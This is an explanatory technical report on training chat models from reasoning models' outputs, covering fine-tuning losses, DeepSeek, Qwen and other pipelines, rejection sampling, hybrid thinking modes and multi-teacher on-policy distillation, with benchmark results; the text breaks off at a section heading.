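# Training general chat models on the outputs of reasoning models: methods, and the evidence from mathematics and code

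## Reasoning models, chat models and what distillation means

Distillation, in machine learning, means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Engineers first used it to compress large models into small ones that were cheap to run. Since 2024, developers of language models have also used it to train general chat models, which answer requests of every kind directly, on the outputs of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before their final answer. Developers want the chat model to improve at competition mathematics and programming without also writing out long reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek passed on the reasoning ability of its R1 models to its chat model DeepSeek-V3 while controlling the style and length of V3's output.

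### Tokens and chains of thought

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a symbol. *MATH 500* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, equates 10,000 characters of mathematical working with about 2,700 tokens, or a little under four characters per token. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. It then repeats the calculation with the longer text as input. Each token requires another pass through the network, so the length of an answer largely determines its price and how long it takes to generate.

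A chain of thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before giving its answer. In 2022 researchers found that very large models solved more problems when the prompt told them to think step by step. These prompts produce short chains, perhaps a few lines of algebra. Developers later created reasoning models, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own answers and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The chains of thought from reasoning models, also called reasoning traces, can be thousands of tokens long.

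Reasoning models' outputs differ from chat models' in structure as well as length. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared answers to the same simple mathematics problem from the chat model GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o followed a single approach and did not check the result, while R1 tried several approaches and repeatedly checked its work. Across many traces, they found that R1 regularly states the goal, breaks the problem down, reaches an interim solution and then re-examines it, often several times. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" tend to mark the points where R1 changes direction.

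A problem from the MATH test, to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, shows why the second look can matter. Vals AI reproduces one model's answer in the brief style. The model replaces cos 10° with sin 80° and applies the identity 1/sin²θ = 1 + cot²θ, which turns the sum into 3 + (cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80°). It then gives the sum in brackets as 8 and concludes that the total is 11, listing the three squares as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, "whose sum is approximately 8". Those values add up to 8.998. The exact sum is 9, so the correct answer is 12.

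A long reasoning trace might start with the same lines and make the same slip. The continuation below is invented, but it has the typical form:

> So the bracket is 8 and the total is 11. Wait, let me add those again. 7.547 + 1.420 + 0.031 = 8.998, so 9, not 8. Check against the original expression: 1.031 + 8.549 + 2.420 = 12.000. Alternatively, do it exactly. The squared tangents of 20°, 40° and 80° are the roots of x³ − 33x² + 27x − 3 = 0, so the squared cotangents sum to 27/3 = 9. The total is 12.

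After the trace, the model writes its answer for the user, which can be as short as the faulty one. A developer who wants a better chat model would like to keep the short, correct answer and drop most of the trace.

By 2026, reasoning models and chat models often share one set of weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes models with a "Non-think" mode that answers directly and two thinking modes, High and Max. A direct mode like this does the job of a general chat model, but modes labelled as direct can still write long answers, as some token counts later in this report show.

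### Two things a teacher can supply

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict an example answer token by token. Write x for the question and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer. Training lowers the loss

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student assigns to each token, given everything before it. The loss falls as the student gives the example's actual tokens more probability.

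The simplest form of distillation leaves this formula alone and changes only the author of the answer. The teacher writes y, and the student trains on it as if a person had written it. The other form uses the probabilities that the teacher computed along the way. At each position the single target token gives way to the teacher's whole distribution q over the vocabulary, and the loss becomes

−Σₜ Σₖ q(k | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p(k | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

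with k running over all possible tokens.

Suppose that, after the words "the bracket equals", the teacher gives "9" a probability of 0.90, "8" a probability of 0.06 and all other tokens the remaining 0.04. If the student is trained on the written answer, its only target is "9", and training pushes its probability for that token towards 1. Training on the teacher's probabilities also teaches the student that 8 is a plausible error here and that most other tokens are not.

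Probabilities carry more information per token than written answers, but they are harder to get. The developer needs access to the teacher's internal outputs, and must either run the teacher during the student's training or store very large tables of numbers. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), a study of machine translation, notes that the first option requires repeated passes through the teacher. A developer can generate written answers once, throw out the bad ones and reuse the rest, even if the teacher is a commercial service that returns only text.

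### Where the method came from

The name goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier compression work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Their models classified images and speech sounds, and their students learned from probabilities. A classifier that sees a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far larger one than "carrot", and such ratios reflect how the classifier generalises. To make the small numbers count in training, Hinton and his co-authors divided the network's raw scores zᵢ by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

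qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A higher temperature T flattens the probability distribution. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The small network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at T = 20. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned about them only from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

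Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended the method to training a student on text the teacher writes. They worked on machine translation, where there are far too many possible output sentences to sum over. They therefore trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and trained the student on its highest-scoring translation of each sentence. This discards nearly all of the teacher's distribution. For German to English, one such translation held on average 1.3% of the total probability. Even so, on English to German, students trained this way did better than students trained on word-by-word probabilities, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

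The step from translations to reasoning came in 2022. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, prompted a model with 175 billion parameters to solve problems step by step, kept the solutions that ended in the correct answer and fine-tuned much smaller models on them. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a student with 6.7 billion parameters scored 33%. The same model scored 5% when it was only prompted to think step by step, and 15% when it was fine-tuned on answers without reasoning. But on SVAMP, another arithmetic set, the student trained on answers alone did better, scoring 21% against 13%. Training on up to 64 different teacher solutions per problem raised the student's MultiArith score to 53%, compared with 79% for the teacher.

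In this older work, the student was smaller than the teacher and was supposed to answer in the same form. Neither need be true when a chat model learns from a reasoning model. DeepSeek built the teacher, R1, on the same 671-billion-parameter base model as the student, DeepSeek-V3, so the two had the same capacity. But the student was meant to answer without the long working, and only experiments can show how much of the teacher's skill survives that restriction.

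### Why developers want short answers

In tests by Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate with thinking switched on but used many more tokens. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition described below, Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) reports a score of 95.4% with thinking, at an average of 17,700 tokens and 3 minutes 32 seconds per problem. Without thinking, the model scored 76.9%, using 1,300 tokens and 17 seconds per problem. At the listed price of $25 per million output tokens, that is roughly 44 cents per problem with thinking and 3 cents without. The gap in accuracy was smaller for programming. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) reports 83.7% with thinking and 75.0% without, with thinking using about nine times as many tokens.

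Other models lose far more accuracy when they answer directly. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 94.0% in High mode on the February 2026 round of HMMT, a competition for high-school students, and 31.7% in Non-think mode. Part of that difference may come from the test conditions, since DeepSeek allowed a context of only 8,000 tokens in Non-think mode and 128,000 in High mode. These pairs of scores show how much accuracy a model can lose by answering directly, and so how much a developer could recover, though they don't measure the effect of distillation.

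Some models write long answers even in direct mode. In Vals AI's AIME results, a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17,500 tokens per problem with thinking off and 16,900 with it on, and its two scores were within two points of each other. With thinking off, the model wrote its long working in the answer itself. A chat model that improves after distillation may also have started to write long working in its answers, so its scores mean little without its token counts.

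Convenience matters as well as cost. A chat service is asked to fix sentences and look up dates as well as to solve the occasional hard proof, and one model that handles all of these is simpler to run than two. DeepSeek uses V4's direct mode for ordinary web search in its chatbot, and recommends it for some software agents whose message format interferes with the thinking modes. More thinking also does not always help. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's accuracy on a given problem peaks at some length of reasoning and falls beyond it, and that R1 could not reliably keep to a token limit set in the prompt.

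### The tests and where scores stand

Most of the evidence comes from four tests. The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Because models pick tokens partly at random, evaluators often run each problem several times and average. With n problems, r runs of each, and cᵢ correct runs on problem i,

pass@1 = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ/r.

A problem solved in six of eight runs contributes 0.75. The related measure pass@k is more lenient because it gives the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

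The **American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME)** is an exam for strong American high-school students. The organisers set two papers a year, each with 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it. The median contestant has historically solved four to six of the 15. Each of a year's 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points of the combined score, so small differences are hard to trust.

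**MATH-500** is a set of 500 problems from MATH, an older and larger collection of competition-style questions in algebra, geometry, number theory and other fields. It is easier than the AIME. It has been public for years, and Vals AI raises the possibility that models were trained on the problems.

**LiveCodeBench** is a set of programming problems from the sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. For each problem, the model writes a Python program that must pass hidden test cases. Version 6 has over 1,000 problems, published between May 2023 and 2025. According to LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench*, each problem has a release date, so evaluators can test a model only on problems released after its training data ends.

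**Codeforces** runs regular contests and gives each participant a rating based on the Elo principle, as in chess. Developers estimate a model's rating using a procedure they choose. For V4, DeepSeek took 114 problems from 14 top-division contests and generated 32 programs for each problem. For each problem, it then drew ten of the 32 programs at random and treated them, in random order, as a sequence of submissions. A solved problem earned the median score of the human contestants who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. The total score determined the model's rank in the contest, and the rank determined a rating. DeepSeek averaged the ratings over the possible draws and over the contests.

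Vals AI has stopped running the first three tests on new models because the top scores have bunched near the ceiling. Its final rankings also include GPT-4o, a leading chat model of 2024:

| Test | GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | Highest score | Top model and date of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 11.9% | 98.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, April 2026 |
| MATH-500 | 74.0% | 96.4% | Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026 |
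| LiveCodeBench | 43.4% | 90.5% | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |

On Codeforces, DeepSeek computed a rating of 3206 for V4-Pro in Max mode, which would place it 23rd among human competitors. Google had already announced a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, according to *A major update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoning mode* (2026). By September, DeepSeek (2026) was phasing out V4-Pro in favour of a newer model. In a live contest, the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

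Compared with these numbers, the score of a 2024 or 2025 student model that climbs from 20% to 40% on the AIME is no longer remarkable. Such experiments remain useful where they compare two models that differ in one known ingredient and are tested on the same benchmark under the same conditions. The conditions matter because evaluators can report different scores for much the same model. GPT-5 has 96.0% on MATH-500 at Vals AI, while Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists it at 99.4% on its high reasoning setting. DeepSeek reports 93.5% on LiveCodeBench for V4-Pro in Max mode, and Vals AI measured 87.5% for DeepSeek V4. These gaps are as large as some of the gains that developers credit to distillation.

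## How a reasoning model's outputs become training data for a chat model

The simplest way to use a reasoning model's outputs is to fine-tune the chat model on them unchanged. The chat model then also learns to write long reasoning, because the fine-tuning loss covers every token of the outputs. Developers who want short answers therefore rewrite, filter or label the outputs first.

### What the fine-tuning loss rewards

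For each token of the teacher's answer, the fine-tuning loss adds ℓₜ = −log p, where p is the student's probability for that token. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.99 adds 0.01, and a token with probability 0.05 adds 3.0. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher's text differs from what the student would have written, such as where a reasoning model writes "Wait" and a chat model would end its answer.

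The loss has no term for correctness. If a trace contains a mistake and later corrects it, the student learns to produce both the mistake and the correction. The loss also rises wherever the student's own solution would differ from the teacher's, even if it is equally good. The marker that ends an answer is a token too, so the student learns the length of the teacher's answers as well as the mathematics. A developer who doesn't want the student to copy something has to take it out of the data before training starts.

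Developers usually leave the prompt out of the training loss, so the student model learns to write answers rather than questions. *Think Twice* (2026), which describes the Metis-1.6 models, calls this a response-only loss.

Long answers can also crowd out short ones. Suppose a training batch holds B answers, and answer i has nᵢ tokens. A developer can average the loss over all tokens,

(Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ) / (Σᵢ nᵢ),

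or average within each answer first and then across answers,

(1/B) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ.

With one trace of 10,000 tokens and one direct answer of 200, the direct answer carries 2% of the weight under the token average and 50% under the answer average. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a single stage of fine-tuning had hurt Nvidia's model on tasks with a long input and a short output. Nvidia then used two stages, the first with the token average to build strong reasoning and the second with the answer average. The switch restored performance on the short-output tasks, and the model kept its reasoning ability.

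When training averages within answers, each token in a 200-token final answer that follows a 10,000-token trace gets about a fiftieth of the weight it would get without the trace. *WeMM-Ecom* (2026), a paper on models for shopping content in the Chinese app WeChat, gives this as the reason for using four thinking prompts for every direct one in the later stages of training.

### The DeepSeek-V3 pipeline, step by step

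DeepSeek assembled 1.5 million examples to fine-tune V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. For mathematics, competition programming and logic puzzles, it generated answers with an internal version of R1. The answers were accurate but had problems with "overthinking, poor formatting, and excessive length". *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar faults in R1-Zero, a related model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Its text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese.

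The internal version of R1 was probably older than the one DeepSeek released in January 2025. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek trained the released version partly on V3's fine-tuning data or on text that V3 wrote. Training data therefore passed in both directions between V3 and R1.

To generate V3's fine-tuning data, DeepSeek first trained a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or code, rather than using R1's answers directly. An invented problem can illustrate each step. How many whole numbers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 6 or 10, but not both? The answer is 200.

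DeepSeek turned each problem into two fine-tuning examples for the expert. One pairs the problem with its original response, in the regular, concise format. Here that might be: "There are 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10. The 33 multiples of 30 are in both groups, so the answer is 166 + 100 − 2 × 33 = 200." The other begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions telling the model to reflect on its work and verify it, followed by the problem, with R1's answer as the target. That answer might run to 2,000 tokens. It might start with 60 as the lowest common multiple of 6 and 10, correct the mistake, reach 200, go back over whether to subtract the overlap once or twice, and finally count in blocks of 30 as a check.

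The system prompt labels the style of each target, so the expert learns to write long, careful responses when the prompt is present and short ones otherwise. Without it, the expert would be trained on two very different targets for the same input and would learn to produce one or the other more or less at random.

DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to extend the careful habits to answers without the label. It sampled the expert's answers at a high temperature, the same T that Hinton and his co-authors used, which flattens the probability distribution from which the model picks its next token. Suppose that with no system prompt and at T = 1, the expert follows a brief solution by ending its answer with probability 0.98 or adding a check with probability 0.02. At T = 1.5, the probability of a check rises to 0.07, so more of the sampled answers contain one. When a check catches a mistake,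 the answer earns a better score, and training makes such checks more likely.

For V3's own later reinforcement learning, DeepSeek scored mathematics by comparing the final answer, which the model had to put in a box, with the known result. It scored programs by running test cases. The experts presumably learned under similar rules. DeepSeek's method then compares the answers within a group that all address the same problem. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

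Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If six of eight answers reach 200 and two reach 233, because they subtracted the overlap only once, each correct answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. DeepSeek reports that after hundreds of steps the expert had learned to use R1's patterns, and that its answers combined them with the original style even when the system prompt was absent.

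When DeepSeek trained the released R1, it sampled at a temperature of 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and lowered it to 0.7 in the second, because higher temperatures in that stage made the text incoherent.

A reward based only on correctness is also the same for a correct answer of 150 tokens as for one of 2,000. If the experts wrote concisely, they must have learned to do so from the original responses or from a length term in the reward that DeepSeek does not mention. The remaining improvement came from the last step, rejection sampling, in which the expert writes several answers to each problem and DeepSeek keeps only the good ones.

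For the invented problem, one candidate might give 233, which a program can reject automatically. Another might reach 200 only after deriving it three times over 1,900 tokens, and another might switch between English and Chinese. The candidate worth keeping would look something like this:

> There are 166 multiples of 6 up to 1000 and 100 multiples of 10. The 33 multiples of 30 appear in both counts, so we subtract them twice: 166 + 100 − 66 = 200. We can check this by counting in blocks of 30, each of which contains 6 numbers divisible by exactly one of 6 and 10. The first 33 blocks give 198 numbers, and 996 and 1000 bring the total to 200.

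The mistaken 60 and the doubts about the overlap are gone, but the check by blocks has survived.

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model for two passes over the full set of 1.5 million examples, which also covered creative writing, role-play and simple questions. For these, the older chat model DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the responses and human annotators checked them. In mathematics and code, V3 therefore learned directly from the expert models and only indirectly from R1.

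DeepSeek reports that V3's post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours used to train the model, or about 0.2%. The total leaves out earlier research and experiments on data, so it probably does not include the compute used for R1 or the expert models.

DeepSeek leaves out some details that another team would need to reproduce the pipeline. It does not state how many answers the experts wrote per problem, what made an answer short enough to keep, or how many of the 1.5 million examples came from the experts. It also does not describe testing the individual steps, so a simpler pipeline might have worked as well.

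### What rejection sampling lets through

Almost every developer now uses some form of rejection sampling. DeepSeek also applied it to R1, keeping about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and adding about 200,000 samples of other kinds. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, generated answers on a large scale, scored them with rewards specific to each domain and cleaned the remainder in several stages.

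The method favours problems that the generator can already solve. If one sampled answer is correct with probability s, then N samples contain at least one correct answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ.

With 16 samples per problem, a problem that the generator solves half the time is almost certain to stay in the data, with eight correct answers on average. A problem that it solves 5% of the time has a 56% chance of staying in and contributes 0.8 correct answers on average. Unless the developer corrects for this, the student trains on many solutions to easy problems and few to hard ones.

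The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built the first reasoning data for its Qwen3 models. The team removed every question that an older chat model could answer correctly without a chain of thought. It then sampled answers from its reasoning model QwQ-32B, and human annotators assessed the answers where that model consistently failed.

A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. In the invented problem, a model could count 167 multiples of 6 and 99 multiples of 10, and the two errors would cancel. The Qwen team therefore removed, as well as wrong answers, responses with heavy repetition, obvious guesswork, a final summary that contradicted the thinking, or unsuitable switches of language or style. It also removed any that looked too similar to its validation problems. Strict filters can shrink a dataset considerably. *ZGCM-1* (2026)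 reports that 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 reasoning candidates, or 58%, passed the filters for the model's general fine-tuning data.

Developers can also select outputs for short reasoning or fast code. For questions about very long documents, Nvidia generated eight traces per question and grouped them by answer. It treated the most common answer as correct and kept the shortest trace that led to it. This method needs no answer key, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. For code that runs on graphics chips, Nvidia tested several candidate programs and kept the fastest one that worked.

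### Full traces, bare answers and summaries

DeepSeek's experts rewrote R1's style before V3 saw it. Other developers keep the teacher's own text and decide how much of it to show the student. Applied to the invented problem, the main options look like this:

| Format | What the student learns to write | What the student never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 2,000 tokens of working, with errors and checks, then the answer | Nothing |
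| Final answer only | "200", perhaps with a short explanation | The working, except for steps that the answer repeats |
| Summary plus answer | Count the multiples, subtract the overlap twice, then the answer | Dead ends and most of the checking |
| Two modes | The full trace when thinking is on, a short answer when it is off | Nothing, but the short answers may owe little to the trace |

Developers usually train on full traces when the goal is another reasoning model. DeepSeek released a series of smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and many teams tried to reproduce them. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of this work, reports that the teams' datasets typically pair mathematics or coding problems with one or more validated traces from R1.

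Training on long reasoning traces alone doesn't produce a good general assistant. After training on 120 billion tokens of them, Metis-1.6 scored 59.6% on AIME problems in its thinking mode but only 32.8% on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. *Think Twice* describes a further stage of 80 billion tokens that added conversation, tool use and instruction following. This stage raised the IFEval score to 71.1%, while the AIME score barely changed, at 60.0%. ZGCM-1 also followed instructions less well when long reasoning made up too much of its training mixture, so its developers adjusted the shares of long reasoning, direct answers and instruction-following examples until they found a balance.

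Training on the final answer alone is easy because most reasoning models mark where the thinking ends. In *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected about 1.3 million questions with R1's outputs and trained one version of a chat model only on the text after the thinking. JetBrains's *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two variants trained from one data mix. For the Instruct variant, the developers likewise discarded all reasoning fields. For the Thinking variant, they kept the reasoning trace for the final turn of each conversation and excluded conversations without one.

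When the trace is removed, the student has to predict the result from the problem and any steps repeated in the final answer. The teacher wrote that answer with the whole trace in context, which made the result nearly certain. If the final answer is only a number, the student gets no example of how to calculate it and can only learn to guess better. Wang and colleagues observed that R1 often leaves the detailed explanation in the trace, so its final answers are too terse for conversation.

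A developer can avoid this mismatch by asking the teacher for a new answer with its thinking switched off. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the Swiss project Apertus used Qwen3.6-27B this way to replace responses that contained traces in the image-related examples for one of its training runs. The new answers contain all the working they need, but they lose whatever accuracy the teacher gains from thinking.

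Instead of the full trace, a training example can include a summary of the reasoning, which shows how the answer was reached in a fraction of the length. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, condense R1's thinking to its essential steps, and placed the summary before R1's final answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is much weaker than R1, and the researchers acknowledge that the summary may lose detail from the original reasoning. They suggest that a developer could instead prompt the reasoning model to include the essential steps in its final answer, but they did not test this.

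Some teacher models can shorten their own reasoning. For the Italian model EngGPT2, developers ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at its low reasoning setting and collected the concise traces for a "turbo" mode (*EngGPT2*, 2026). They then translated the traces into Italian and generated new answers from them. The student still writes out some reasoning before it answers, but less of it.

Access to the teacher model can determine the choice. Developers of closed models mostly hide the full traces, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard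 technique.

A developer who cannot see the teacher's reasoning traces can still ask it for more than a bare answer. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) asked the teacher for a brief solution and then asked it to expand that solution. The experiments used only the text that the teacher showed to any user, not its hidden reasoning or its probabilities.

### One model with a thinking mode and a direct mode

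DeepSeek used the system prompt to label answers as long or short, then trained the expert model until it no longer needed the label. Hybrid models keep such a label permanently so that the user can choose between the two kinds of answer. Qwen3's "thinking mode fusion", from 2025, is a well-documented example.

The Qwen team first turned its large models into reasoning models by training them on a small set of long traces and then using reinforcement learning. In the fusion stage, it fine-tuned these models on a mixture of thinking and direct examples. For the thinking examples, the reasoning model answered questions from the earlier training, and the team selected responses by rejection sampling. This helped preserve the model's reasoning because it was training on text it already tended to produce. The direct examples covered code, mathematics, creative writing, translation and other tasks,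 and the team assessed their quality with automatically generated checklists.

A flag in the user's message or the system prompt turns thinking on or off. Thinking is the default, so the team left the flag out of some thinking examples. In longer conversations, the team inserted several flags at random, and the model learned to follow the most recent one. Every response has a marked block for thinking. The block is empty in direct examples, so both kinds of response share one format. A developer who wants a direct answer can insert the empty block at the start of the response, and the model continues as if it had finished thinking.

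After this training, the model can also answer from unfinished thinking. When the thinking reaches a length limit set by the user, the software cuts it off, adds a sentence stating that time is short, and lets the model answer from what it has so far. The Qwen team never trained the model on unfinished thinking, and attributes the ability to the mixture of the two modes.

For the smaller Qwen3 models, the team skipped most of these stages. It trained them on a larger model's outputs in both modes, then used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. This took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the full process.

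In a hybrid model, the fine-tuning loss does not link a direct answer to the trace for the same problem. Training on traces improves direct answers only through the weights that both modes use. Qwen3's largest model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 with thinking and 40.1% without, so most of the ability it showed with long traces did not carry over to its direct answers.

Developers have since tried other ways to build the two modes. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, trained separate experts for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, then fine-tuned a single hybrid model on their outputs, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025). For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. It varied the length penalty and the context window during reinforcement learning so that each specialist learned to reason at a different length. It later merged the specialists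 into one model.

The modes can also interfere with each other. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, found that when it trained on both kinds of data together, the much longer thinking examples could dominate, and the model would start thinking when the user had asked for a direct answer. For its A.X K1 model, it had fine-tuned one copy for reasoning and another for direct answers and averaged their weights,

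θ = α·θ_think + (1 − α)·θ_direct,

before further training, as the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) explains. That training used the same prompts with both a long and a concise response. For the successor, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single run without the averaging step, again with a thinking response and a direct response for every prompt. Because the prompts are identical, the model can't infer the mode from the topic or difficulty of the question and has to rely on the instruction. The thinking responses still made up about 13 of every 14 tokens.

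Better data reduces the interference but does not remove it. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compares a hybrid model in direct mode with a model trained only to give direct answers. The hybrid's answers were longer and still contained words typical of reflection. The best earlier training recipe reduced the number of these words but did not fully separate the two modes. The Qwen team later released models without a switch between modes, such as Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which has no direct mode (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

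## Learning from several specialist teachers on the student's own answers

Most of the methods described so far train the student on text that another model wrote beforehand. The student learns to predict each token from the teacher's preceding words, but in use it must continue from its own, which can differ. Suppose that, in the earlier problem about multiples of 6 and 10, the student writes that there are 167 multiples of 6 instead of 166. If the teacher never made that mistake, no training example shows the student how to recover from it. Its next sentences build on the wrong count and move further from the training data.

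Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and its effect grows with the length of the answer. If a student has a 0.1% chance of straying from the teacher's kind of text at each token, 86% of its 2,000-token answers will stray at least once. Full reasoning traces help somewhat because they include mistakes and corrections, but they show the teacher's mistakes rather than the student's.

### A grade for every token

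On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by having the student write the training text. The student samples an answer to a prompt, and the teacher processes the finished answer in a single pass to compute the probability it assigns to each of the student's tokens. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. The updated student writes new answers for the next round, so the training text continues to reflect what the student currently produces.

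With p_S for the student's probabilities and p_T for the teacher's, training minimises

E Σₜ [log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_T(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)],

where E is the average over answers y that the student samples. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and it reaches zero only when their probabilities agree.

Suppose that after "the number of multiples of 6 is", the student assigns a probability of 0.5 to both "167" and "166", while the teacher assigns them 0.05 and 0.95. If the student picks "167", the penalty is ln(0.5/0.05) = ln 10, or about 2.3. If it picks "166", the penalty is ln(0.5/0.95), or about −0.64, which acts as a small reward because it is negative.

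In the group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used, every token of a wrong answer receives the same negative advantage, even in the correct steps. When a teacher grades the student's answer, the penalty falls mainly on the mistake. As in fine-tuning, however, the formula doesn't check whether the result is correct, and it penalizes the student for a sound step that the teacher would have phrased differently. The teacher also grades the marker that ends the answer, so the student still learns to write answers of the teacher's length, which are short only if the developer chooses a concise teacher.

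The divergence is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability. Like the loss that Hinton and his co-authors used, the forward form weights by the teacher's probability, so the student has to cover everything the teacher might write. Suppose the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student always uses the first. The reverse divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69, but the forward divergence is infinite because the student gives the second method no probability. The reverse form therefore lets a student concentrate on one good method. Its drawback is that a method the student almost never uses rarely appears in its answers, and so has almost no weight in the loss.

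### From one teacher to a dozen

Developers had used on-policy distillation to train small models such as Qwen3's, and in 2026 they began using it to merge several specialists. Reinforcement learning for mathematics needs an answer checker, while reinforcement learning for software repair needs thousands of isolated machines that run tests. When a developer trains one model on everything at once, improving one skill can undo progress in another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this the "see-saw" effect and proposes multi-teacher on-policy distillation as a remedy.

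*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure's three stages in detail. First, the developer fine-tunes a base model on broad data. The developer then trains separate copies of that model as specialists, each with reinforcement learning suited to its domain. Finally, another copy becomes the student and answers prompts from all the domains, while the specialists stay fixed. Each prompt has a domain label, so the mathematics specialist grades the mathematics answers and the programming specialist grades the programs.

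DeepSeek's V3.2, like V3, learned from answers written by specialist models, and then went through a joint round of reinforcement learning. For V4, DeepSeek instead had the specialists grade the student's own answers. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it used more than ten teachers and compared the student's probabilities with the teacher's over the whole vocabulary. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models that learned from several teachers.

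Two Korean models from the summer of 2026 illustrate the main technical choice, how much of the teacher's distribution to use. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), published in August, describes seven specialist teachers, one each for tool use, professional documents, software engineering, long documents, mathematics, code and science, and chat. The company trained six with reinforcement learning and the software engineering specialist by fine-tuning on successful solutions. For each token that the student wrote, the teacher returned only its probability for that token.

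Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes twelve specialist teachers: three for reasoning, five for agents and tools, and four for preferences and conduct, such as safety and declining to guess. At each position in the student's answer, training compares the student's and the teacher's probabilities for all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary.

In the example above, the full comparison gives 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 × (−0.64) = 0.83 every time. The single-token method gives either 2.30 or −0.64, depending on which token the student wrote, and reaches 0.83 only on average. The full comparison is less noisy but takes far more computing resources. Upstage calculates that the teacher's scores alone would take about 26 gigabytes for each small batch. Its software instead sends, for each position, the 4,096 numbers from which the teacher computes its scores, and rebuilds the scores in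 slices on the student's side.

Other developers use something in between. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) describes four teachers that each supply probabilities for their 32 most likely tokens and one combined probability for the rest. The method also uses the forward divergence, though the student still writes the answers.

Neither Korean company added a reward for correct final answers. Upstage argues that each specialist already learned from such rewards, so its probabilities reflect them. Without the reward, the student also needs to write only one answer per prompt instead of a group, so each training step can cover more prompts. But Upstage gives up a chance for the student to surpass its teachers.

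### How much of each specialist's gain survives

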